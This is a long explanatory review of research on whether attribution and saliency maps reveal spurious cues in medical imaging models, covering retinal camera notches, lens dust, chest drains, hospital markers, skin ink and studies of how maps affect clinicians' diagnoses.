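The watermark stood out in the maps whether or not it had helped the network tell cats from dogs. Across the confounded and balanced networks, its presence in the test picture explained 70% of the variation in its measured importance for integrated gradients, while the type of training explained 2%. Its importance was slightly higher in the confounded networks, and the difference was statistically significant but too small to detect by looking at a map.

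A map can also easily miss a network's use of something absent, as the column without watermarks shows. In the confounded collection, a missing watermark indicates a cat as strongly as a watermark indicates a dog. Yet the confounded networks' maps gave the empty watermark area only 1.11 times the average importance, less than the maps of networks that had never seen a watermark.

Clark and colleagues conclude that the maps mainly reflect how much a feature stands out in the picture. Their experiment supports this for the question they asked, whether highlighted pixels carry information about the label, but it is weaker evidence that the networks did not respond to the watermark. Networks trained without watermarks had an AUC of 0.90 on clean pictures, 0.87 on balanced ones and 0.85 on confounded ones, so the unfamiliar logo did disturb their predictions. Some of the highlighting in those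 maps may therefore show what the networks actually used. Clark and colleagues did not report how much each picture's score changed when the watermark appeared, which would have helped to settle this.

The measure also ignores the signs of the attributions, one of the choices that Sundararajan and Taly criticised in 2018. Large positive and negative values inside the watermark could cancel out, leaving the watermark with little net effect on the score.

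A further experiment is harder to explain away. The researchers reversed the brightness code, so that 0 meant white and 1 meant black, and trained new networks. The pictures looked the same and the networks were about as accurate as before, but in the confounded and balanced networks integrated gradients now gave the watermarked area *less* importance than the same area without the watermark. This is at least partly because the formula's default baseline is an input of zeros, which had become a white image, and a pale watermark is close to white. Deconvolution, an older method that runs the network's operations in reverse, still highlighted the watermark.

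Clark and colleagues found a similar pattern when they changed the lightness of whole pictures, using 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles. In the confounded version, they darkened half the animals and brightened half the vehicles. Networks trained on this version had an AUC of 0.97 on similar pictures but only 0.64 when lightness no longer went with the class. For four of the five methods, the importance of lightness rose in brightened pictures and fell in darkened ones, whatever the network had learned. Only deconvolution behaved as one would hope, giving lightness extra importance in both brightened and darkened pictures, and only for the confounded networks.

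The study tested only one basic design, in small networks that sorted everyday photographs. The result is still relevant to the notch, a sharp mark beside a black border. Integrated gradients gives zero to a pixel that has no effect on the network's output, but image networks apply the same edge-sensitive filters across the whole picture, so probably very few pixels have no effect. The highlight therefore suggests that the retinopathy network responded to the notch, but not that it had learned to associate the notch with disease.

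### Finding a cue that nobody suspects

Unlike Clark and colleagues, a developer checking a medical model usually doesn't know where to look. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied that situation in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They planted artifacts in images, trained models that verifiably relied on them, and measured how well three kinds of explanation would reveal the artifact to someone who did not know about it. The three kinds were attribution maps, methods that measure a model's sensitivity to a named concept, and methods that rank the training images by their influence on a prediction.

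All three kinds were ineffective when the user did not already know about the artifact, especially when it was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Attribution methods also falsely indicated that a model depended on an artifact. A notch is relatively easy to detect with a map, because it has a definite place and shape and an ophthalmologist can recognise it as foreign. A slight blur or tint from one clinic's camera would have no definite place or shape, and its highlight might fall on ordinary retina.

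Researchers do not agree on how to score explanation methods when the cue is unknown. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a measure for comparing different kinds of explanation in this situation, and according to its subtitle, some of them may be effective.

Comparing many maps may reveal a pattern that a single map cannot. SpRAy clusters the maps of a large set of images, grouping those on which the model seems to use the same strategy. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations*, used it to find images with and without a confounder. It worked poorly when the features were complex or when very few images broke the link between confounder and label, which is a serious limitation for medical data, where such exceptions may be rare. In the same study, explanations were more useful for repairing models. Correction methods based on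 them generally beat the alternatives, although the most consistent one trained models on counterfactual images, which are real images altered to change the model's prediction.

### Comparing maps with experts' markings

Researchers have also compared maps with lesions that specialists outlined by hand. Van Craenendonck, Elen and colleagues (2020), in *Systematic Comparison of Heatmapping Techniques in Deep Learning*, trained three retinopathy networks on the Kaggle photographs and applied ten map methods to photographs from an Indian collection. They divided each photograph into a 10-by-10 grid, picked the 15 squares with the most outlined lesion area, and counted how many were also among the map's top 15. They gave tiny lesions such as microaneurysms extra weight, because these make up only 1% of the outlined pixels but matter for early diagnosis.

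Average agreement ranged from 21% to 51%, depending on the network and the map method. Every combination beat a random map, but even the best missed about half the squares. The team had cropped the photographs to remove edge effects, so notches are unlikely to explain much of the disagreement. Grad-CAM maps of chest X-rays also match radiologists' outlines poorly, especially for small or irregular findings.

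Poor agreement with specialists' outlines does not show that a map is unfaithful. In the Indian collection, the specialists outlined only four types of lesion and left out new vessels and several other vessel changes that occur in retinopathy. Van Craenendonck and colleagues suggest that their networks may have used some of these, but did not investigate this. A network may also need only some of the lesions, since a few microaneurysms are enough to show that an eye has retinopathy. If the network relies on a shortcut, a faithful map should disagree with the specialists.

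*Clinical Validation of Saliency Maps for Understanding Deep Neural Networks in Ophthalmology* (Ayhan, Kümmerle and colleagues, 2021) gives examples of the first two problems. Some maps of the study's retinopathy networks marked haemorrhages that nobody had outlined. The networks seemed to rely on small lesions and often ignored large haemorrhages, so the maps left much of the outlined area blank.

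Besides comparing outlines, their study tested whether the highlighted areas affected the networks' disease scores. The researchers covered patches of each image with random noise, starting with those rated most important on the map, and recorded how far the score fell. They repeated the test with the patches ordered by the specialists' outlines and with the patches in random order.

The methods that agreed best with experts were not always the best at finding the regions that influenced the score. For retinopathy, SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients over noisy copies of an image, was one of the two methods that agreed best with the specialists, but it ranked last of the 14 methods at finding patches whose removal lowered the score. In the networks for macular degeneration, a different retinal disease, integrated gradients ranked twelfth for agreement with the specialists and first for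 lowering the score, although its lead over many of the other methods was not statistically significant.

Guided Backprop did well on both measures for retinopathy, although it failed the scrambling test in 2018. Its maps may follow small, sharp structures regardless of what the network has learned. Many of those structures in a diseased retina are lesions, so a map could highlight the right places without showing much about the network.

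The macular degeneration networks also gave the clearest evidence that a region outside the experts' markings can affect a model's output. Ayhan and colleagues used cross-sectional scans of the retina in which specialists had outlined pockets of fluid, and covered patches of the scans with noise to see how the network's score changed. Once the outlined fluid was covered, covering more patches in the specialists' order lowered the score no faster than covering patches at random, but covering them in the order given by the maps lowered it further. The maps had also marked the fovea, the centre of the macula, which the specialists had not outlined. Ayhan and colleagues think the networks had learned to use changes in the fovea's shape caused by the fluid. However, patches of noise do not occur in real scans and may themselves disturb a network, and the comparison with random patches only partly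 addresses this concern.

### What a map cannot guarantee

Better methods may not solve the whole problem. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2024) that some widely used methods can do no better than random guessing at inferring certain facts about a model's behaviour. The result covers methods that are complete and linear, including integrated gradients and the popular method SHAP. A method is linear if its attributions for a weighted sum of two models are the same weighted sum of its attributions for each model. The proof also assumes the model could be any function from a fairly rich class, a condition neural networks easily meet.

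The main difficulty is that a pixel's attribution doesn't show how the score would respond to a small change in that pixel. Suppose a model depends on a single pixel, and its score is 0.2 when the pixel is black and 0.6 at the pixel's value in the photograph. Completeness requires the attribution to equal the difference, 0.4. But making the pixel slightly brighter could raise the score, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on whether the score is still rising at that value, falling after an earlier peak, or level.

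A pixel with an attribution of zero can still affect the score. In the earlier example, where the score is the smaller of two pixel values, 1 and 3, the pixel with the value 3 has an attribution of zero, but turning it black would reduce the score from 1 to 0.

The theorem describes what can happen across all the functions in the class, but training does not pick functions at random. Most of the maps Ayhan and colleagues tested were better than chance at finding patches that mattered. But a doctor with one map of one photograph cannot tell from the map alone whether it works in this case. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know about the model, then running it repeatedly to find out.

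A highlight on the notch is therefore a reason to suspect that the network uses it. Anyone with access to the network can test this by replacing the notch with plain black border and leaving the rest of the photograph unchanged. If the network uses the notch, the score should change. If the score hardly changes, either the network made little use of the notch in that photograph or another trace of the camera, such as its colour tint, was enough without it.

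## How reliable is the expert's judgement that a region is irrelevant?

A doctor may judge a highlighted region irrelevant when it contains a real lesion, so that an ordinary lesion is mistaken for a model flaw or an undiscovered sign. The doctor may also accept a region that has nothing to do with the disease, in which case the model's flaw goes unnoticed.

### What retina specialists missed

*Grader variability and the importance of reference standards for evaluating machine learning* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) measured how often specialists overlook known signs. Three retina specialists graded 1,813 fundus photographs independently, then discussed every photograph on which they had disagreed until they agreed on a grade. The researchers compared the specialists' original grades with this consensus, which they used as the reference standard.

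Individually, the specialists detected 74% to 82% of the photographs with moderate or worse retinopathy, with specificities of about 99%. Using the majority of their three grades improved detection but still missed 25 of the 210 cases, and in 22 of those the majority grade was no retinopathy. The majority grade was less accurate for mild disease, in which microaneurysms are the only sign, and was no retinopathy in 58 of 125 cases.

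The specialists were therefore more reliable when they saw a lesion than when they saw none, at least in diseased eyes. After discussion, they found retinopathy in about 5% of the 1,549 photographs that the majority had called healthy. All three said they had been more precise in these discussions than doctors are in everyday practice.

Three general ophthalmologists graded the same photographs, and another review examined why their majority grade differed from the specialists' consensus in 193 cases. Missed microaneurysms accounted for 69 of these. Another 39 were disagreements over whether a mark was a lesion or an artifact, such as dust on the lens. The ophthalmologists' grade was too high in 33 of the 39, apparently because they mistook an artifact for a lesion. It was too low in the other six, which suggests they dismissed a real lesion as an artifact.

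A doctor could easily reject a highlight on one of those missed microaneurysms. Gulshan and colleagues' network, the one behind the 2019 map, received photographs reduced to 299 by 299 pixels. Krause and colleagues note that a microaneurysm may fill one pixel or less at that size. Its highlight could be tiny, and the doctor might have to enlarge the original photograph to see what lies under it.

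These figures describe grades for whole photographs, which the doctors examined without a map. A doctor checking one highlighted spot may well do better than one searching the entire retina. The consensus also came from the same three people looking at the same photographs, so it can reveal a textbook sign that they overlooked, but not a sign that none of them knew.

A doctor's rejection of a highlight is also less reliable when more of the map's highlights mark real signs. Suppose a doctor recognises 80% of highlighted microaneurysms and correctly rejects 99% of all other highlights. If 500 of 1,000 highlights mark real microaneurysms, the doctor rejects 100 real ones and 495 others, so about one rejection in six is a mistake. If only 100 highlights mark real ones, the same doctor rejects 20 real ones and 891 others, so about one rejection in 46 is a mistake.

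### How maps change what doctors conclude

Several experiments have measured how seeing a map changes doctors' accuracy. In the retinal experiment, Taly, Joseph and colleagues (*Using a deep learning algorithm and integrated gradient explanation to assist grading*, 2019) had nine ophthalmologists read 1,804 photographs each. The doctors saw a photograph alone, with the model's grade, or with the grade and an integrated-gradients map. Three retina specialists adjudicated the reference standard.

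The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) describes a similar experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans without help, then with a model's prediction, and then with a SmoothGrad map as well.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether maps protect clinicians from a bad model. They randomised 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The clinicians read case descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. They judged two cases without help, then six with a model's predictions. For three of the six, the predictions came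 from an ordinary model, and for the other three they came from models the researchers had deliberately biased. About half of the clinicians also saw maps.

The table gives accuracy in each experiment. The assisted figures for the hospital clinicians come from adding the reported changes to their unaided accuracy.

| Readers and images | Unaided | With prediction | With prediction and map |
|---|---|---|---|
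| Ophthalmologists, diseased retinas | 47.5% | 56.9% | 61.5% |
| Neurosurgeons, brain scans | 82.5% | 87.7% | 88.5% |
| Hospital clinicians, ordinary model | 73.0% | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Hospital clinicians, biased models | 73.0% | 61.7% | 63.9% |

Most of the benefit came from the prediction. The neurosurgeons' small further gain from the map was not statistically significant. In the retinal study, doctors with both the grade and the map did better on diseased eyes than the model alone, which scored 57.5%. For most photographs, though, the map added nothing to the grade. It helped when disease was present and the model was uncertain, when the image was poor, and when proliferative disease showed features that doctors often miss, such as scars from laser treatment. This fits the findings about missed lesions, since a map is most useful when it shows doctors something they would otherwise have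 missed.

In *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks in Diabetic Retinopathy Grading*, Biswas, Khan and colleagues (2025) report that grades and maps together also reduced the ophthalmologists' accuracy for patients without retinopathy. One possible reason is that a map scaled to its own highest scores highlights something even in a healthy eye, and a doctor who expects highlights to mean disease may then diagnose retinopathy that isn't there.

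### Did the maps expose the biased models?

One of the biased models in the hospital study predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, its maps highlighted signs of age, such as bone density, in bones outside the lungs. In one example, some clinicians diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who did not have it.

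The biased predictions lowered accuracy by 11.3 percentage points without maps and by 9.1 points with them. The estimated benefit of the maps was 2.3 points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), so the study did not reliably show that they help, although a benefit of several points remains possible. Even a benefit of 7.2 points would have offset only part of the loss in accuracy.

The main outcome was the clinicians' diagnosis, not their opinion of the highlighted regions, so the cause of the failure is uncertain. Some may have ignored the map, while others may have noticed the bones and assumed there was a good reason to highlight them. The trade publication Healthcare Dive reports that nearly 67% of the participants did not know that models could be systematically biased. Most participants were hospital generalists, and radiologists might have reacted differently to a pneumonia map that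 highlighted bone.

Developers cannot assume that a model is sound just because the clinicians using it have not objected to its maps, and clinicians' approval is also weak evidence. The review that describes the neurosurgeons includes a survey in which 97 clinicians rated Grad-CAM maps as understandable and trustworthy, but the ratings do not show whether the clinicians could tell a good prediction from a bad one. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, warns that a persuasive explanation may increase trust without improving that ability.

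### A map shows where, but not what

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued in 2021 that a map shows where a model found something important but not what it found, so the viewer has to interpret it. For example, a map might highlight a patch of retina that contains a small haemorrhage, a blood vessel and a slight yellow tint from the camera. The map could look the same whichever of the three the network used, but an ophthalmologist will assume it used the haemorrhage. If the patch in another eye contained only the vessel and the tint, the same doctor would probably call the highlight irrelevant, even though the network may have used the tint in both eyes.

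The doctor's verdict thus depends partly on whether a familiar lesion is nearby. This is one way confirmation bias, the tendency to disregard information that conflicts with existing beliefs, can affect how doctors read the maps. *Explainability agreement between dermatologists and five visual explanations techniques* (2023) raises the problem for skin cancer, where dermatologists often use the border of a mole to diagnose melanoma and many maps emphasise edges regardless of what the network has learned. A map that only traces the border can therefore look like good clinical reasoning. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (2026) calls this kind of effect an "illusion of interpretability" and describes it as especially risky when the highlights match clinical intuition.

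Maps may still be good enough to expose gross errors. *The emerging role of artificial intelligence enabled electrocardiograms in healthcare* (2023) argues that they are better suited to detecting when a model focuses on the wrong thing than to explaining its reasoning. It cites COVID-19 models that used parts of the chest X-ray outside the lungs, such as the marker indicating a portable X-ray. Sicker patients are more likely to need a portable X-ray, so the marker predicts a worse outcome.

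An expert can object to a highlight on a marker without knowing exactly what the network detected, because nothing about a marker can be a sign of lung disease. The same is true of the notch. But the maps of the biased pneumonia models were almost as blatant and did not reliably help the clinicians. A developer looking for faults across many maps has a better chance of noticing them than a clinician diagnosing one patient.

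Normal-looking tissue is harder to judge. *Predictive modelling of brain disorders with magnetic resonance imaging* (2023) says that a model for Alzheimer's disease should not give much weight to skull thickness, but that maps could help researchers discover new disease markers in the brain. An expert can readily object to a highlight on the skull, but can object to one on normal-looking brain or retina only because it shows no known sign. The retina specialists made most of their mistakes when judging that no known sign was present, and even when that judgement is correct, the region may contain an unknown sign.

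### Agreement with experts as a yardstick

Zhu, Noseworthy and Doyle nevertheless propose, in *Is our attention misplaced?*, judging models by their agreement with experts as well as by their accuracy. They compared an older type of image network with a vision transformer, a newer design, on chest X-rays and mammograms. On the chest X-rays, the transformer's maps agreed with radiologists' annotations on 94.7% of pixels, against 88.1% for the older network. The transformer was also more accurate, and the researchers concluded that its attention was "not misplaced".

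Their measure counts every pixel on which the map and the annotation match, including those that neither marks. If an annotation covers 5% of an X-ray, a blank map agrees with it on 95% of the pixels. On a healthy person's X-ray, which has no annotation, a blank map scores 100%. The transformer may therefore have scored higher partly because its maps mark fewer pixels. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that radiologists differ in what they mark, and that the chest annotations were boxes that included irrelevant pixels.

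Biswas and colleagues used a more lenient test of whether retinopathy networks follow the criteria of the human grading scale. They checked whether any of the top 3% of pixels in each integrated-gradients map fell on a lesion. In an image of 50,000 pixels, the top 3% is 1,500 pixels. If lesions cover 1% of the image, 1,500 randomly chosen pixels would include about 15 on lesions, so a network could easily pass without using the lesions.

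A stricter measure of overlap would fix these problems but not the circularity. For example, one retinopathy network might use only known lesions, while a second uses the same lesions plus a change in the vessels that nobody has described, and diagnoses more eyes correctly. If networks are scored by the share of their attribution that falls inside the specialists' outlines, and 40% of the second network's attribution falls on the vessels, it scores 60% and the first scores 100%. A developer who chose between them by this score would discard the more accurate network because it used a sign the specialists didn't know about.

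Experts and networks can also make the same error. If graders mistake a recurring speck of dust for a microaneurysm, a network trained on their grades may learn to do the same. Its maps would then match the graders' outlines.

Krause and colleagues seem to have found a real case in which experts' oversights hid an improvement. They gave their network sharper images and measured how well it detected mild or worse retinopathy. The gain was only about 1% when judged against the specialists' majority grades, but the AUC rose from 0.952 to 0.984 when judged against the consensus grades they reached through discussion. The sharper images probably let the network find microaneurysms that the majority had overlooked, which would have counted as false alarms under the majority grades. Discussion corrected the grades because the specialists could recognise a microaneurysm once someone pointed it out.

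In the paper's introduction, Biswas and colleagues suggest that if humans and networks turn out to use different criteria, the two might complement each other, or developers might teach the networks the human criteria. Teaching them these criteria makes sense when the networks rely on shortcuts, but it would also remove any useful sign that the criteria leave out.

### An automated judge

Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, used a language model to judge relevance. Their example was pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, which doctors often treat with a chest drain. The drain is visible on an X-ray, so a classifier can learn to detect the treatment instead of the disease. The researchers maximised this risk by training on 576 X-rays with both a pneumothorax and a drain and 576 with neither.

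The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to split the activity inside an X-ray network into 12,288 features, each of which responds to some visual pattern. They kept the 120 features that best separated the two groups of X-rays. For each feature, they gave the language model Claude Opus 5.5 the five training X-rays on which the feature was most active, with the active areas marked, and had it rate how spurious the feature was from 0 to 10.

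The judge's instructions listed the accepted evidence of pneumothorax, including the visible edge of the lung, an area without lung markings and the collapsed lung itself. One version also mentioned the drains, while the other described spurious cues only in general terms. Even with the general version, the judge gave high spuriousness scores to drains, electrode leads, printed text and the black strip at the edge of the picture. It would presumably have given a camera's notch a high score too.

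The automated judge's answers depended on how its instructions were worded. With instructions that mentioned drains, it identified 24 features as tubes or drains. With general instructions and the same images, it marked 38 features as spurious but included only 18 of those 24, even though a tube is not evidence of a collapsed lung. An automated judge can therefore be inconsistent about a known cue, much as human graders disagree about microaneurysms.

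Fel and colleagues then trained classifiers to rely less on the patterns that the judge had flagged. They divided patients into four groups by whether they had pneumothorax and whether they had a drain, and reported the accuracy in the worst group. This was 33.3% with ordinary training and 56.0% with training on balanced data. Several versions that used the judge's ratings matched or exceeded the balanced result. This is useful evidence that doesn't depend on the judge's own list, because the test included patients who had a drain without pneumothorax or pneumothorax without a drain. But each group contained only 25 patients, and 56% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

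The test could show whether the method had reduced reliance on drains, but not whether the judge had also flagged a real but unknown sign. The general instructions count "other findings that merely tend to co-occur" as spurious, and a new sign of pneumothorax would look like such a finding until someone established its connection with the disease. The judge was to score ordinary anatomy near the middle, and the researchers acted only on scores of 8 or more. An unfamiliar pattern in the ribs or the heart's outline might therefore survive the audit, while one that the judge recognised as a separate finding might not.

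The list also depends on what the model is for. Chest drains and the laser scars that the retinal maps helped doctors notice are both traces of treatment. The scars help a doctor recognise an eye with proliferative disease, but a classifier that relies on a visible drain is of little use for finding an untreated collapsed lung.

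## When have unexpected cues turned out to be artefacts?

Researchers have traced several unexpected cues in medical models to the way clinics took or collected the images. In some cases, they changed the cue or the data and measured the effect on the predictions. In others, including the notch from 2019, the evidence is mainly which regions a map highlighted.

### Dust and laser scars in retinal photographs

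The best-documented retinal case involves dust. In *DR|GRADUATE* (2019), Araújo, Aresta and colleagues trained a retinopathy network on the Kaggle photographs and tested it on Messidor-2, a French collection. The network graded several healthy eyes as having mild retinopathy, and its maps highlighted small spots. These spots were in the same place in photographs of different eyes, which suggests they were dust on the camera lens rather than microaneurysms.

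The network scores a 20-by-20 grid of overlapping patches, each for the worst lesion it seems to contain, and the highest score sets the grade for the whole photograph. The map shows these scores, so its top-scoring patch is the one that produced the grade. However, a patch is about a quarter as wide as the photograph and contains much more than a speck of dust. The researchers did not report erasing the dust to see whether the grade returned to healthy. The repeated position is still strong evidence that the dust caused the grade, especially as three specialists had agreed that the eyes were healthy.

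The network correctly graded only 54% of the healthy eyes in Messidor-2 and graded about 40% as having mild disease. In four other collections, it correctly graded 70% to 81% of healthy eyes. Dust accounts for some of the errors in Messidor-2, but Araújo and colleagues did not count how many. They found that the network's uncertainty scores tended to be low when it misclassified such artifacts as lesions, so a doctor could not rely on those scores to catch the errors.

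Dust is an artefact, but here it was probably not a shortcut, since nothing suggests that dusty lenses were more common in the training photographs that showed retinopathy. The network had correctly learned to look for small dark dots, which dust resembles. Krause and colleagues found that ophthalmologists sometimes make the same mistake. *Residual-CycleGAN based Camera Adaptation for Robust Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* (2020), which tested networks on photographs from unfamiliar camera brands, reports that differences in colour or white balance between cameras can easily lead a model to mistake dust for a small haemorrhage.

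The same network learned a misleading cue from its labels. The Kaggle labels appear to count eyes with laser scars as proliferative disease, even when the photograph shows no new vessels. The network learned to give eyes with these scars the highest grade, and often missed the new vessels and large haemorrhages that define that grade. It correctly graded 35% of the proliferative eyes in the Kaggle test set and 17% of those from a Portuguese screening programme. Araújo and colleagues attribute much of this poor performance to the labels, but the training set also contained few proliferative eyes.

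### Can a network recognise the camera?

The 2019 guess about the notch depends on a network being able to tell cameras apart and benefiting from doing so. A network can tell them apart even without a notch. For *Disentangling representations of retinal images with generative models* (2024), Müller, Koch and colleagues used 75,989 EyePACS photographs of healthy eyes, taken with 14 types of camera. They cropped each photograph tightly around the retinal disc and masked it to a standard shape, which probably removed most notches.

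They then trained a network to store information about the patient's age in one set of features and about the camera in another. A simple classifier could still identify the camera from the age features with an accuracy 28% above chance, compared with 45% from the camera features. When they replaced age with ethnicity, the camera was almost as easy to identify from the ethnicity features (44% above chance) as from the camera features (47%). The ethnicity features predicted ethnicity itself only 9% above chance.

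Some of this overlap may come from the design, because the network had to learn about cameras for the second set of features. But camera type was also confounded with ethnicity in the data. In a related model that generated retinal images, photographs of Indian patients clustered with those from one Canon camera, so a network could use the appearance of that camera's images to guess a patient's ethnicity.

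Newer models carry the same kind of information. *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (2026) examined 11 networks that turn pictures of blood cells into general-purpose features. The study balanced cell types across four scanners so that a classifier could not use the mix to guess the scanner. Even among cells of a single type, the classifier's mean score for identifying the scanner was 0.990, where chance is 0.25. The study also found that differences between scanners contributed to a fall in accuracy when a cell classifier was given images from a new scanner.

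A classifier can sometimes identify the camera or hospital from a model's features even when the model does not rely on that information for its diagnoses. The title of *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* (2026) indicates that a classifier can identify the site of a brain scan from a network's features before pretraining. The scans contain information about the site, and even an untrained network passes some of it along. Whether a diagnostic model uses this information depends on whether it helped predict the labels during training.

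Training can also discourage a network from keeping information about the camera. In *Robust retinal identity matching for patient identity verification and retrieval*, Vargas Quiros, Bontempi and colleagues (2026) trained a network to recognise individual eyes from 227,004 photographs. Different cameras had photographed the same eyes over periods of up to three decades, so the network had to match eyes across cameras. They also shifted the colours at random and blanked out parts of some pictures. The resulting features carried only weak information about the camera, yet searches using them ranked the right eye first 99.7% of the time in the study's own collection.

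No published study seems to have measured how much the notch itself changes a retinopathy grade. Some recent designs try to keep such marks out of the decision. The network in *Look at What Matters* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) bases its grade only on features at locations inside the retinal disc, and its training discourages it from repeatedly favouring the same coordinates. This should exclude a separate mark in the black border. However, a program finds the disc by its brightness and keeps the largest connected area, so a lit notch that touches the disc might count as retina. Features inside the disc can also contain information from their surroundings. The network graded photographs from unfamiliar collections better than the models it was compared with, but it differs from them in several other ways, so that result does not show how much a notch affects the grade.

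A change of camera can also reduce accuracy without anyone finding the cue responsible. In *From Canon to Nikon* (2026), Tang used an unchanged retinal foundation model, a network trained on many images for reuse in different tasks. She trained simple classifiers on its features using Canon photographs from Brazil, then tested them on Nikon photographs. The AUC for retinopathy barely changed, from 0.940 to 0.946, but the AUC for haemorrhages fell from 0.804 to 0.569. The Nikon photographs were also more than twice as likely to be of inadequate quality, mainly because of how they framed the retina, so the look of the camera's images may not have caused the drop.

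The loss also depended on the classifier. With the classifier that Tang had selected on Canon data, agreement with the specialists on the five-step retinopathy grade fell from 0.692 on Canon photographs to 0.527 on Nikon ones. A different classifier, using the same model's features, did slightly better on the Nikon photographs than on the Canon ones.

### Pneumonia and the hospital

In 2018, John Zech and colleagues carried out the most thorough early investigation of a hospital cue, training networks to detect disease on chest X-rays from several American hospitals. Zech's account, *What are radiological deep learning models actually learning?*, describes the maps that worried them. One map for an enlarged heart highlighted the heart, but also the word "PORTABLE" and the marker technicians place on the patient to distinguish left from right.

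Another map was for an X-ray that the network gave a 5% probability of pneumonia, higher than for about 97% of the collection. The strongest support came from the lower edges of the image, while two of the most suspicious areas of the lung counted against pneumonia. The network seemed to have reached a reasonable answer without the evidence a radiologist would use.

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues tested the hospital explanation with new data in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (2018). A network could identify the hospital system from an X-ray almost perfectly. Knowing the hospital system helped predict pneumonia, because 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai in New York had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). A rule that ranks every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH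 one has an AUC of 0.861 without using any information from the lungs.

The network trained on both collections had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two sources, but only 0.815 at Indiana University. The drop might have had other causes, since Indiana's patients and equipment also differed. The researchers therefore selected training X-rays so that pneumonia was either equally common at both hospitals or ten times as common at one. The tenfold difference improved the network's results on X-rays from the two training hospitals, but not on those from Indiana.

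This is good evidence that networks use differences between hospitals when they exist, but it does not establish that they identified the hospital by its markers. They could have used the contrast, the framing or many other traces of the equipment. The explanation for the word "PORTABLE" is also untested, because the NIH collection does not record which X-rays came from portable machines.

### Ink, chest drains and COVID-19

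In skin cancer, researchers could test a suspected cue by adding it to the patient's skin. Dermatologists often mark a suspicious mole with surgical ink before removing it, so ink may appear more often in pictures of melanoma. Winkler, Fink and colleagues tested a commercial melanoma detector in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019). They photographed 107 harmless moles before and after drawing on the surrounding skin, and digitally added ink to pictures of 23 melanomas. They also cropped the pictures to show little besides the mole. The counts below come from the sensitivities and specificities they reported.

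| Pictures | Melanomas flagged, of 23 | Harmless moles flagged, of 107 |
|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 22 | 17 |
| With ink | 23 | 58 |
| Cropped | 23 | 3 |

The moles were the same in each row, so the 41 extra false alarms must come from the ink or from small differences between the two photographs. The experiment cannot show how the detector learned to respond to ink, and a link between ink and melanoma in its training pictures is only the most likely explanation. The cropped pictures also produced fewer false alarms than the unmarked ones, so the detector may have been responding to other, unidentified things in the surrounding skin.

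Chest drains are harder to test this way, because researchers cannot put a drain into a patient for an experiment. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019), Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues instead had a radiologist label which pneumothorax X-rays in the NIH test images showed a drain, and about 80% did. The network's AUC for pneumothorax was 0.94 when the patients with the disease had drains and 0.77 when they did not. Patients without drains have often not been treated yet, so the network did worse on the patients who would benefit most from a diagnosis.

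The two groups of patients may differ in more than the drain, so a gap between them does not prove that the drain caused it. But a drain lets trapped air out, so the lung expands again and any remaining air around it is usually harder to see. Without the shortcut, we would expect the network to do worse on treated patients, not better.

The classifiers that Fel and colleagues trained in 2026 also failed on the patients for whom the drain was misleading, although the researchers had chosen the training data to encourage this failure. Similarly, Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025), in *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, cite earlier work reporting that models can learn to use heart monitor cables as a cue for atelectasis, in which part of a lung loses its air.

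The hospital problem became more extreme during the COVID-19 pandemic. Many developers took X-rays of infected patients from one collection and of uninfected people from another, so any difference between the collections could predict the diagnosis. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee examined networks trained this way in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2021). Their networks had an AUC above 0.99 on new images from the same sources but below 0.8 on images from other hospitals.

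Saliency maps highlighted text markers and the borders of the X-rays. The researchers then used a second kind of network to generate counterfactual images, in which both the markers and the lungs changed. They also swapped markers between some X-rays by hand and found that this could change the score. The loss of accuracy at other hospitals had revealed a problem, and the swaps confirmed that the markers were part of it. Because the counterfactual images also changed the lungs, the networks may have used some real signs of disease as well.

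### Beer and refried beans

In *The risk of shortcutting in deep learning algorithms for medical imaging research*, Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) trained neural networks to predict from knee X-rays whether patients avoided beer or refried beans. A knee X-ray should not contain this information. They used more than 25,000 X-rays from a long-running American study of osteoarthritis. The AUC was 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans, well short of accurate but clearly above chance.

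Doctors would not take this result as evidence that eating beans changes the knee. The networks could also predict which clinic had taken an X-ray, and diet differs between regions, so they may have relied on differences between clinics. But a knee X-ray can also indicate a patient's sex, age and weight, all of which may be related to how much beer the person drinks, so the result need not come from an equipment artefact.

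The experiment did not identify the cue or measure any loss of performance it caused at another hospital. It is more useful as a warning about how little an AUC above chance can establish. If the researchers had tested for a plausible disease and found an AUC of 0.73, a reader might have accepted that the knee contained a new sign of that disease.

### When a map is the only evidence

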